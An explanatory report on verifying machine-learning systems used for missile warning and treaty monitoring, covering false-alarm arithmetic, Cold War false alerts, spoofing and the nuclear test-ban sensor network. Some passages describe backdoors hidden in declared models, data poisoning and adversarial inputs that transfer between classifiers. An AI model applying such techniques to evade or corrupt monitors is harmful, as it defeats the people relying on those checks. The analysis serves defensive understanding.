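# Verifying machine-learning systems that monitor rival states and warn of attack

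## What monitoring and warning systems decide, and what verifying one means

States watch one another with satellites, radars, seismometers and radio receivers. They look for missile launches, nuclear tests, new deployments and breaches of treaties, and they increasingly use machine learning to sort the sensor data. *Monitoring* is collecting and interpreting data about what another state is doing. An *early-warning system* is a set of sensors, software and people that monitors for an attack and must report one very quickly, so that the state has time to decide how to respond.

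*Verification* means establishing that a claim is true. Diplomats mostly use the word for checking that a state complies with an agreement, whereas an engineer asked to verify missile-warning software checks that the system does what its owner says it does. The first kind of verification depends on the second, because a finding that a state has cheated is no more reliable than the instruments used to make it.

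Machine learning makes monitoring instruments harder to verify. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), traditional arms-control monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI systems before they happen.

### From sensor to decision

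A school fire alarm has the same parts as a missile-warning system. The smoke detector in the corridor is the sensor, and the cable to the control panel is the data link. The panel runs a small *classifier*, a program that assigns each observation to a category, in this case smoke or steam from the kitchen. The caretaker who goes to look is the analyst, and the head teacher who sends everyone into the playground is the decision-maker.

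In missile warning, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars on the ground and in the air track the missile later in its flight (Anand, Arias and colleagues, 2021). *Preemptive Discussions*, the paper that describes this sequence, notes that radar may be the only means of detection for states without advanced satellites. The readings go to command centres. In the United States, detection and tracking are already semi-automated, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Machine learning is used mainly to classify the detected objects. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

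Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat. That decision needs political and military context that the software may lack, because a satellite launch, a missile test and the opening of a war can all begin with a hot plume.

The analyst also makes a decision, which *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models as a choice between alerting the principal now and waiting until more is known. The choice depends on the signals, how likely an attack seemed beforehand, how much lead time a response needs, and what the analyst believes the principal wants to hear about. Analysts therefore produce missed attacks and false alarms of their own.

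Faults can accumulate along the chain without anyone attacking the system, as they did in a civilian warning system on December 4, 2025. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the error to five seismic stations. Three gave false readings because of malfunctioning communications, one had a broken seismometer, and one in a town had picked up local noise. The processing centre misidentified the combined signals as an earthquake, its safeguards against such signals were insufficient, and the alert reached people's phones. The agency soon cancelled it. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told the broadcaster KQED that this was the first "through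 and through false alert delivery" to result from something in the field.

### What an alarm is worth

Two numbers describe a detector. Its *detection probability* is the chance that it raises an alarm when the event is real. Its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing of the kind has happened. A commander looking at an alarm needs to know something else: given this alarm, how likely is an attack? That also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks occur at all, before anyone considers a sensor reading. Bayes' rule combines the three, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

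P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose the probability of an attack is one in a million per scan, the detector catches 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 scans without an attack. In 100 million scans there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99. The other 99,999,900 scans yield about 10,000 false alarms. So 99 of about 10,099 alarms, or 0.98%, are real.

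Cutting false alarms would make alarms far more reliable than improving detection would. A detector that caught every attack would raise the chance that an alarm is right only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms to one per million scans would raise it to about 50%. These figures assume one attack per million scans, which is a high rate. A system that scans every ten seconds completes a million scans in under four months, so it would face about three attacks a year. At the original false-alarm rate, it would also raise a false alarm roughly every 28 hours.

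The same problem arises outside missile warning. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test never misses a case and clears 99% of healthy people, yet a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. The article also describes how Welsh police used face-recognition software to scan about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible criminals, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong.

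An alarm is more likely to mean a real attack during a crisis, because an attack is already more likely. If the prior probability of attack rises from one in a million to one in 1,000 and the detector stays the same, the probability that an alarm means a real attack rises to about 91%. That result depends heavily on the one in 1,000, which is a judgement about a rival's intentions that nobody has measured. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says in its abstract that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy", and that it is an open question how that doubt should weigh in a decision about nuclear war. A fault that staff would dismiss in a quiet month can look like an attack in a crisis, which is part of what made the false alarms of the Cold War dangerous.

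A detector's false-alarm rate is better supported by evidence than its detection rate. Every uneventful day supplies data on false alarms, but Anand and colleagues point out that operational data on nuclear attacks do not exist, so developers must train and test on artificial data and scenarios. Even the false-alarm rate, when measured in peacetime, may not hold in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to ensuring that AI is safe for nuclear decision-making tasks.

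### Three questions inside "is it verified?"

Asking whether a monitoring system "is verified" can mean any of three questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The questions are whether the data are authentic, whether the program is the one its owner declared, and whether the system performs well against someone trying to fool it.

**Are the data authentic?** *Data authentication* means using cryptographic and physical methods to show that data came from the stated sensor and that nobody altered them on the way. Authentication can fail even when no sensor has misread anything. In November 2026 hackers used Ukraine's official emergency app to warn residents of Kyiv of an imminent nuclear strike, according to nuclear-news' *Hackers send fake nuclear threat alert to Ukraine emergency app* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The messages, partly in misspelt English,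 also announced a chemical threat and street fighting.

But authentic data can be false. Ships broadcast positions they get from satellite navigation, and a transmitter that imitates the navigation signals can make a ship report a false position. Georgia Tech researchers examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels and found 31 areas of persistent abnormality, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of such deception over a wide area, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation. Some tracks showed physically impossible movements. A digital signature on each broadcast would have proved which ship sent it but would not have corrected the false position.

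**Is the program the declared one?** This is harder to establish when the equipment spends time in a rival's hands. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem for radiation detectors that inspectors might one day use on nuclear warheads. The host state needs to know that the equipment is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets, which arms controllers call certification. The inspectors need to know that the equipment works and that the host has not tampered with it, which is usually called authentication. Here authentication covers the whole instrument, so it is broader than data authentication. The two needs conflict because the access that reassures the host also gives it its best opportunity to tamper. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that lapsed in February 2026, inspectors who supplied their own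 equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The inspectors' own check was mostly that the neutron detectors responded to a calibration source.

Checking a program file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, is not enough to rule out tampering. Vavrek and colleagues show that a setting outside the file can make an untouched program load a doctored component. Their method instead tests the instrument as a whole. Before handing it over, the inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings and record the outputs. When it comes back, they repeat the sequence and compare the outputs.

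Radioactive decay is random, so two runs never match exactly, even without tampering. The team therefore compares the two energy spectra channel by channel, dividing the squared difference between the counts by their sum, which is the variance expected from chance alone. An average near 1 means the runs agree, and an average far above 1 means something has changed. In a laboratory demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, the method detected both types of tampering the researchers tried, though these were fairly simple attacks they had designed themselves. The inspectors must still choose a threshold for accusing the host, which determines the false-alarm rate.

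Confirming that a program is the declared one reveals less about how it will behave if it is a trained classifier than if it is a counter. Avin and Amadae (2019) observe in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that developers can scrutinise the learning algorithm, but cannot scrutinise the behaviour it has learned as thoroughly as they can written rules. Lin (2025) writes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that people must infer the reasoning of such a program because nobody wrote it down. The declared program may even contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that its builder put there and that appears only on inputs the builder chooses. Because the backdoor would be part of the declared model, checking that every number matches the declaration would not reveal it.

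Ordinary testing does not show whether a system will perform well against an opponent. Brown warns in *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative blog, that models that score highly on representative test data can fail on data that someone has manipulated, or that are merely unusual.

### Noise, spoofing and adversarial inputs

Noise is unintentional interference. For example, charged particles in the upper atmosphere disturb navigation signals, and traffic shakes seismometers. If conditions stay the same, the operator can measure the error rate and plan for it.

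*Spoofing* is feeding a sensor or data link a false signal so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) distinguishes it from jamming, in which a stronger signal drowns out the real one. Operators can usually tell that something is wrong when a receiver is jammed, but a spoofed receiver may show them a plausible false position.

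An *adversarial input* is an input that someone has deliberately made so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The error comes from a weakness in what the classifier has learned, so it can occur even when the sensor works properly and the link is secure. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describe experiments in which a few stickers on a road sign misled an image classifier. People can still recognize what many adversarial images show, which suggests a rough test of whether an input would also mislead a person. A counterfeit radar echo would mislead both the software and a person watching the screen, whereas an adversarial input would often mislead only the software.

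The boundary between spoofing and adversarial inputs is not sharp, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green class adversarial data as a form of spoofing in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They treat *data poisoning* separately, in which an attacker corrupts the examples the system learns from, long before any alarm. The distinction between spoofing and adversarial inputs matters because the remedies differ. Authenticating the data does not protect against a real object made to confuse the classifier. An analyst may catch the error by looking at the original image, but not from the label alone. Anand and colleagues worry that people's tendency to trust machines too readily may be stronger in a crisis, when this check would matter most.

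Adversarial inputs also make the alarm calculations less reliable. The 99% detection rate in the worked example is an average over the attacks in some test set, but an opponent does not choose an attack at random from that set. If the opponent finds a way to disguise a launch that the classifier always misses, and uses it, the probability of detecting that attack is zero, even though the 99% is still correct for the test set.

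Attackers do not need a copy of the model to find such weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues report that an input made against a substitute model often works on the target as well, so secrecy gives only partial protection. Attackers do not need sophisticated methods either. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and these relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. Many defences looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. The more promising approaches, including certificates that a small change to an input cannot alter the answer, reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

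It is uncertain how much of this applies to nuclear warning. Anand and colleagues describe an adversarial attack on an early-warning system as something "one could imagine" and cite no instance. Avin and Amadae expect problems to appear first in peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay images or simulators that planners use to test strategies. They argue that the core systems get close security attention, but that learned programs are more likely to enter through the peripheral ones.

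### Who wants the answer, and what each side knows

The operator wants to know whether to believe the alarm. It has the best access to the system but still cannot test it on a real attack.

Each nuclear state also has reason to want its rival's warning system to avoid false alarms, because a false alarm could lead the rival to launch missiles at a country that has not attacked. The state being watched may also want that system to be bad at finding its submarines and mobile launchers. If the monitoring equipment is on its own territory, it wants proof that the equipment collects only what the two sides agreed.

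Third parties (governments, international bodies and publics) also have to decide whether to back an accusation. They often have only the conclusion and the reputation of whoever announces it, without the raw data or the program.

Economists call a situation *asymmetric information* when one party knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. In monitoring, both sides have such knowledge. The *inspected state*, whose activity is being monitored, knows what it has been doing, and the *inspecting state* knows what its sensors miss, how often they are wrong, and which areas they don't cover. The inspecting state has a reason to keep these limits secret, because revealing them would help the inspected state cheat. An inspected state that is innocent also has little reason to speak up, because a guilty one would claim innocence too.

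The problem extends to accidents. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* quotes a passage on the design of a crisis simulation played by AI models, in which some moves escalated by accident. Only the player who made such a move knew it was an accident, and the opponent, who saw the action, had to guess the intent.

One side can sometimes use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. She wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be wrong half the time,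 so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red, or anything about balls she hasn't shown him.

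## Missile-attack warning: the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 and the move to learned detectors

False signs of attack are routine in missile warning, and crews usually dismiss them within minutes. In 1979 and 1980 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed warnings and passed them to three other American command posts. When a reading looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second-level conference added senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third level would have added the president.

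*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 1,544 routine first-level conferences in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third. One of the four was a falling rocket body that the radar at Mount Hebo misidentified as a submarine-launched missile, another was a real Soviet training launch, and the other two began inside NORAD's own computers.

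### Two alarms from inside the computers

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at its backup in Maryland showed a massive Soviet strike, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had got into the live display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack wasn't real.

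Officers elsewhere noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, because they also received data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no launches. A second-level conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared to NORAD's own assessment.

By then at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. The physicist Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews of the American land-based Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Both accounts can be right if the crews received a warning but no order to raise their alert level.

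The cause is less clear than the popular story of a technician loading the wrong tape suggests. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The Archive also retells a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, in which the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and came within a minute of calling Carter. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour in Gates's story would better fit the next alarm.

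A false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit in the minicomputer that prepared these messages began replacing zeros with 2s at random. The screen at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, records that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

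NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and different posts were shown different attacks. The second-level conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. NORAD then added software to catch a recurrence, but the software missed the fault when it came back on June 6, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

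Brown told Carter that the June failures had weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. The crews had handled the stray data well, but Hart and Goldwater worried about whether they could have handled a real attack that followed it. An opponent who understood the system might send the stray data on purpose.

NORAD addressed the known causes of the false alarms. It changed the format of the line-check message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, NORAD also built a separate test facility for $16 million so that developers would no longer test software on the live system. But false events had not stopped, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of later testimony.

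### Two alarms from the sensors

The Soviet Oko satellites watched American missile fields from up to 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. They viewed them almost edge-on, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the detectors used infrared wavelengths at which hot exhaust shines brightly and the cold atmosphere absorbs reflected sunlight. The atmosphere also hid the missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres at one likely wavelength, or 30 to 40 at the other. The designers accepted a later warning in return for fewer false alarms.

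Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lined up. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above the base reflected a burst of sunlight into the sensor. The system reported one launch at first and eventually five.

The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, expected an American attack to be massive, so he decided that the alarm was false. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. The radars could not have picked up the missiles until some minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a radar detection was little evidence of a false alarm. Forden estimates that the episode lasted less than ten minutes.

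Petrov's main argument was about American strategy, and it would have failed if reflections from the clouds had produced more false launches. Forden thinks that a report of hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire its own missiles. From the next year, the Soviet Union apparently kept a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, and engineers changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

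The alarm of January 25, 1995 began when Russian radars detected a real rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. The radars could measure its height and speed but not much detail, and several features matched a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. A burnt-out stage trailed the rocket at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and the nosecone came off at a similar height and speed. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that Minuteman missiles would take to Moscow, where a nuclear explosion could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

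Forden and colleagues infer that satellites reassured the Russians by showing no launches from the American missile fields. The satellites could not detect Trident missiles launched from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, most likely because of a bureaucratic error, according to the Nuclear Museum.

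People still disagree about how dangerous this was. President Boris Yeltsin announced soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, disputed this in an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). He said the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin that day and that officials could plausibly have staged the briefcase scene the day after. He rated the danger three out of ten. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Russia has never released the official details.

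### Confirming an alarm with two kinds of sensor

The American system had a rule for such cases, which the military calls dual phenomenology. A satellite first detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, and a radar must then track a solid object. The two measurements depend on different physics, so something that fools one often won't fool the other. Sunlight on a cloud is bright in the infrared but gives no radar echo like a missile's. The rocket body that fooled the Mount Hebo radar had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

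During the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars correctly showed no attack. Their data exposed the error because it reached the command posts directly, without passing through NORAD's computers. SAC's duty officer had standing orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct data with NORAD's version before alerting them.

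Waiting for the second sensor uses up warning time. Forden and colleagues put the warning from Soviet radars at up to 15 minutes, and the satellites were meant to extend it to perhaps 30, so a commander who waited for the radars would lose about half the warning. A Trident fired from the Atlantic left even less time, since it could destroy Moscow within ten minutes of the first radar detection. The political scientist Bruce Blair, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that American planning moved the wrong way in the late 1970s, because plans to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way weakened the safeguard of confirming the attack first.

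The rule also depends on both sensors working. By 2000 most of Russia's warning satellites had failed or drifted, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that they could operate for no more than 17 hours a day.

### What a second detector is worth

In the earlier worked example, one scan in a million coincided with an attack. The detector caught 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm on one scan in 10,000, so only about 1% of its alarms were real. Operators could add a second detector with the same error rates and respond only when both raise an alarm.

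If the two detectors' errors are independent, both will flag about 98 of the 100 attacks in 100 million scans. The probability that both raise a false alarm on the same scan is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, so this should happen about once. About 99% of double alarms (98 of 99) would therefore be real attacks. Requiring both detectors to agree would miss about one more attack per hundred than relying on one.

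Independence does nearly all the work here. Let *c* be the chance that the second detector gives a false alarm on a scan where the first has already given one. Then:

P(attack | both alarms) = 0.99² × P(attack) ÷ [0.99² × P(attack) + 0.0001 × *c* × P(no attack)]

For independent detectors, *c* is one in 10,000. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 double alarms will be false and 98 will be real, so the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 2%.

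| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm (*c*) | False double alarms in 100 million scans | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 2% |

Each detector has the same false-alarm rate in every row, so testing the detectors separately would not reveal which row applies. The operator has to test them on the same events and measure how often they are wrong at the same time.

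In November 1979 three command centres displayed the same false attack. The matching displays were not independent confirmation, because all three came from one computer system. The June 1980 fault was easier to recognise because it generated random numbers that made the screens disagree.

Learned classifiers can link the errors of physically different sensors in a less visible way. Suppose one program interprets infrared images and another interprets radar tracks, but their development teams trained both on simulated attacks drawn from the same intelligence estimate. If that estimate omits a new kind of research rocket, both programs could label it a missile, and the second alarm would add little evidence to the first.

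A single deception can have the same effect. A real rocket on a threatening path is both hot and solid, so it would set off both sensors without any forged signal. A false message inserted where the two data streams meet would corrupt both. Even separate models may share a weakness, since adversarial inputs made for one often work on another.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide, because the attacker needs to defeat only one sensor to prevent confirmation. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) expect that a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide incoming missiles, to leave less time for a response. They expect that a terrorist group or smaller state would be more likely to fake them, perhaps to start a war between two larger powers.

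### What is in service and what is planned

The American warning systems in service in late 2026 are still semi-automated, and the more ambitious uses of machine learning that Agahi describes are mostly plans or possibilities. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and flag connections that analysts might miss. The Northrop Grumman program to filter out false missile tracks was still in development in 2024. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor by its unusual readings.

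Whether machine learning is already in use for missile warning or only planned depends partly on how the term is defined. Anand and colleagues note that warning systems have used AI and machine learning in a broad sense for decades, and they expect deep learning to enter through narrow tasks such as image recognition. Comparing heat signatures is also an old task. Hart and Goldwater describe how, in 1980, American satellite data were matched against earlier Soviet launches. Engineers used to choose which features to match, but a learned detector derives them from examples and may use features that nobody would have chosen.

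### Training on attacks that have never happened

There are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, but there are many of related events. Missile tests and space launches show what a rocket plume looks like, and American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. Harmless events are even more plentiful. NORAD's 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 all followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors, and by 2000 Russian engineers had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena.

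A program can learn from these recordings to tell a known missile from a forest fire. But the recordings include no attack in which an opponent launches hundreds of missiles at once while jamming radars and using decoys, so developers have to simulate one.

A simulation can be no more accurate than the intelligence used to build it. Falcone and colleagues note that a model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one, and that there may be too few real events to validate the result. A score of 99% on simulated attacks is evidence only that a program recognises the kinds of attack its developers imagined. Even with a perfect simulator, it takes a great many tests to establish that an error is rare.

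Simulations also leave out harmless events that nobody has thought of. The designers of Oko had studied reflected sunlight carefully and built the whole system around avoiding it. If they had trained a classifier on simulated clouds in 1982, they would probably have simulated the diffuse reflections they expected, and the classifier could have passed every test and then failed at the equinox. Adding the glint to the training data would have been a real improvement, but like the other repairs, it would have come only after the 1983 alarm.

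A large stock of realistic simulated attacks is a hazard because the data can be mistaken for a real attack. In November 1979, test data caused a false alarm that briefly fooled NORAD's staff. Developers of learned detectors need far more realistic data of this kind, and they will have to keep it well away from the live system, as NORAD learned to do.

### The case for learned detectors, and the problem of trust

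Supporters of machine learning start from the limits of the people who must detect and respond to an attack. According to Falcone and colleagues, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and an effective counterstrike needs at least five to launch, which leaves about 25 minutes at most to detect and assess the threat, reach the president and make a decision. Submarine-launched missiles can leave much less time. The number of sensors and nuclear-armed states has also grown, so crews have more to examine in the same few minutes. They do this work while tired. The Nuclear Museum quotes the Russian journalist Oleg Falichev on warning officers so exhausted at the end of a shift that they cannot feel their hands or feet.

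Anand and colleagues argue that faster and more accurate software could reduce both false alarms and missed launches and give leaders more time to think. The argument is serious because people also made mistakes in the Cold War cases, such as letting test data near the live display. But leaders would benefit from the extra time only if they used it to check the alarm. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson fears that AI will tempt them to act confidently when they should be cautious.

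Critics also expect learned systems to make errors that crews find harder to recognise. In June 1980 crews could tell something was wrong because the missile counts jumped and 220 missiles were shown as having landed, though no one had noticed any impacts. A classifier that misreads sensor data may output the usual label with a high confidence score. Agahi proposes software that looks for malfunctions, which could help. It would work best on faults similar to ones already seen, but each of the four alarms had a different cause.

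The best-supported objection concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for further information. Johnson cites psychological research in which people were slow to trust an algorithm, trusted it more as it proved reliable, and then kept trusting it despite signs that it was wrong. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft, and army investigators named automation bias as a factor.

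This bias is especially bad in missile warning, because the correct answer is almost always "no attack". Falcone and colleagues point out that a system that keeps giving that answer will seem more accurate than it is. In the worked example, a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 999,999 scans out of a million. Years of such success would persuade a crew to trust it, but would give them no evidence of how it handles an attack or how much to believe its first alarm. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new, and an officer who had used them for ten years without an alarm might have believed them.

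The usual answer to automation bias is to keep a person in charge of the decision. According to Johnson, studies suggest that this alone does not correct the bias, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do in a group. Training works somewhat better, since participants who had learned about the bias made fewer errors of certain kinds.

Access to the raw data would probably help more. In 1979 and 1980 officers found the mistake by looking at what the satellites and radars had detected. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional American sergeant in 2028 who can no longer do this, because an upgrade has hidden the data on which the software bases its verdict. Nobody can read the output of so many sensors, which is why the military wants the software, but the crew would need only the original image and radar track for the few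 objects that set off an alarm, and enough practice to interpret them.

Falcone and colleagues also support a policy called "decide under attack", proposed by the retired admiral James Winnefeld, in which the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. This would make a false alarm less dangerous and give the crew time to wait for a second sensor. They acknowledge that an opponent might fake an attack convincingly on several systems at once, wait for the order, and then cut the communications needed to cancel the strike.

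## The nuclear test ban network: a monitoring system that rivals share

The International Monitoring System (IMS) monitors for nuclear tests with a worldwide network of sensors, and it has stations in many countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Every state that has signed the test ban treaty can have the data and draw its own conclusions. By contrast, a state that runs a missile-warning system keeps the data to itself, so nobody outside can check its alarms.

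The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it will enter into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it, and several have not. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs the treaty's monitoring network provisionally. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) cites the inadequacy of the monitoring systems as one factor.

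### Two decades of joint tests

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed much of the network long before diplomats agreed to ban all nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty had left underground tests legal after the two sides disagreed over inspections. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva acted on a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral states. The group's task was to design and test an exchange of seismic data. Its mandate did not include judging whether the exchange would be good enough to police a ban, because that was a political question.

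The group's first full test ran for two months in late 1984. Stations in 37 countries sent short summaries of the signals they had recorded, such as arrival times and amplitudes, over the telecommunications network that weather services use. Other countries could do little to check from a summary whether a reported signal was real. In a second test, in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves, and four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed them. The group then settled on a single centre. A third test began in January 1995 at a prototype centre near Washington and was still running while diplomats negotiated the treaty, which adopted the same basic arrangement of one network, one centre and access for every member. By the time governments had to decide whether to rely on such a system, their own scientists had spent years operating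 versions of it.

### Four kinds of sensor

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of construction:

| Stations | What they record | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
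| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

The CTBTO certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025. In October 2026 it certified one in Antarctica that completed the American share of the network, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

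Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests, but they cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one. Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear. The gas reacts with almost nothing and can seep out through rock, though it may take weeks to escape or never do so. After North Korea's test of February 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days later. Reactors and factories for medical isotopes also release xenon, so the CTBTO has placed mobile detectors in Japan to measure the normal background. Using xenon to check seismic detections resembles the missile-warning rule that radar must confirm a satellite detection, except that nobody has to decide within minutes.

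Raw data reach the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time, and the same communications network carries raw and processed data to the signatories. The centre publishes lists of events but does not accuse anyone. Under the treaty, the member states make the final judgement about what an event was.

### From ground motion to a reviewed bulletin

Wind, traffic and ocean waves keep every seismometer moving, so software must first decide when something unusual has arrived. It compares the average size of the signal over a short window, for instance the last second, with the average over a much longer one, for instance the last minute:

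ratio = short-term average ÷ long-term average

Steady noise, however strong, keeps the ratio near 1. When a seismic wave arrives, the short-term average jumps before the long-term average does, the ratio crosses a fixed threshold, and the software records a detection. It then measures the wave's arrival time, amplitude, direction of origin and *slowness*, which depends on how steeply the wave came up and so gives a rough distance to the source.

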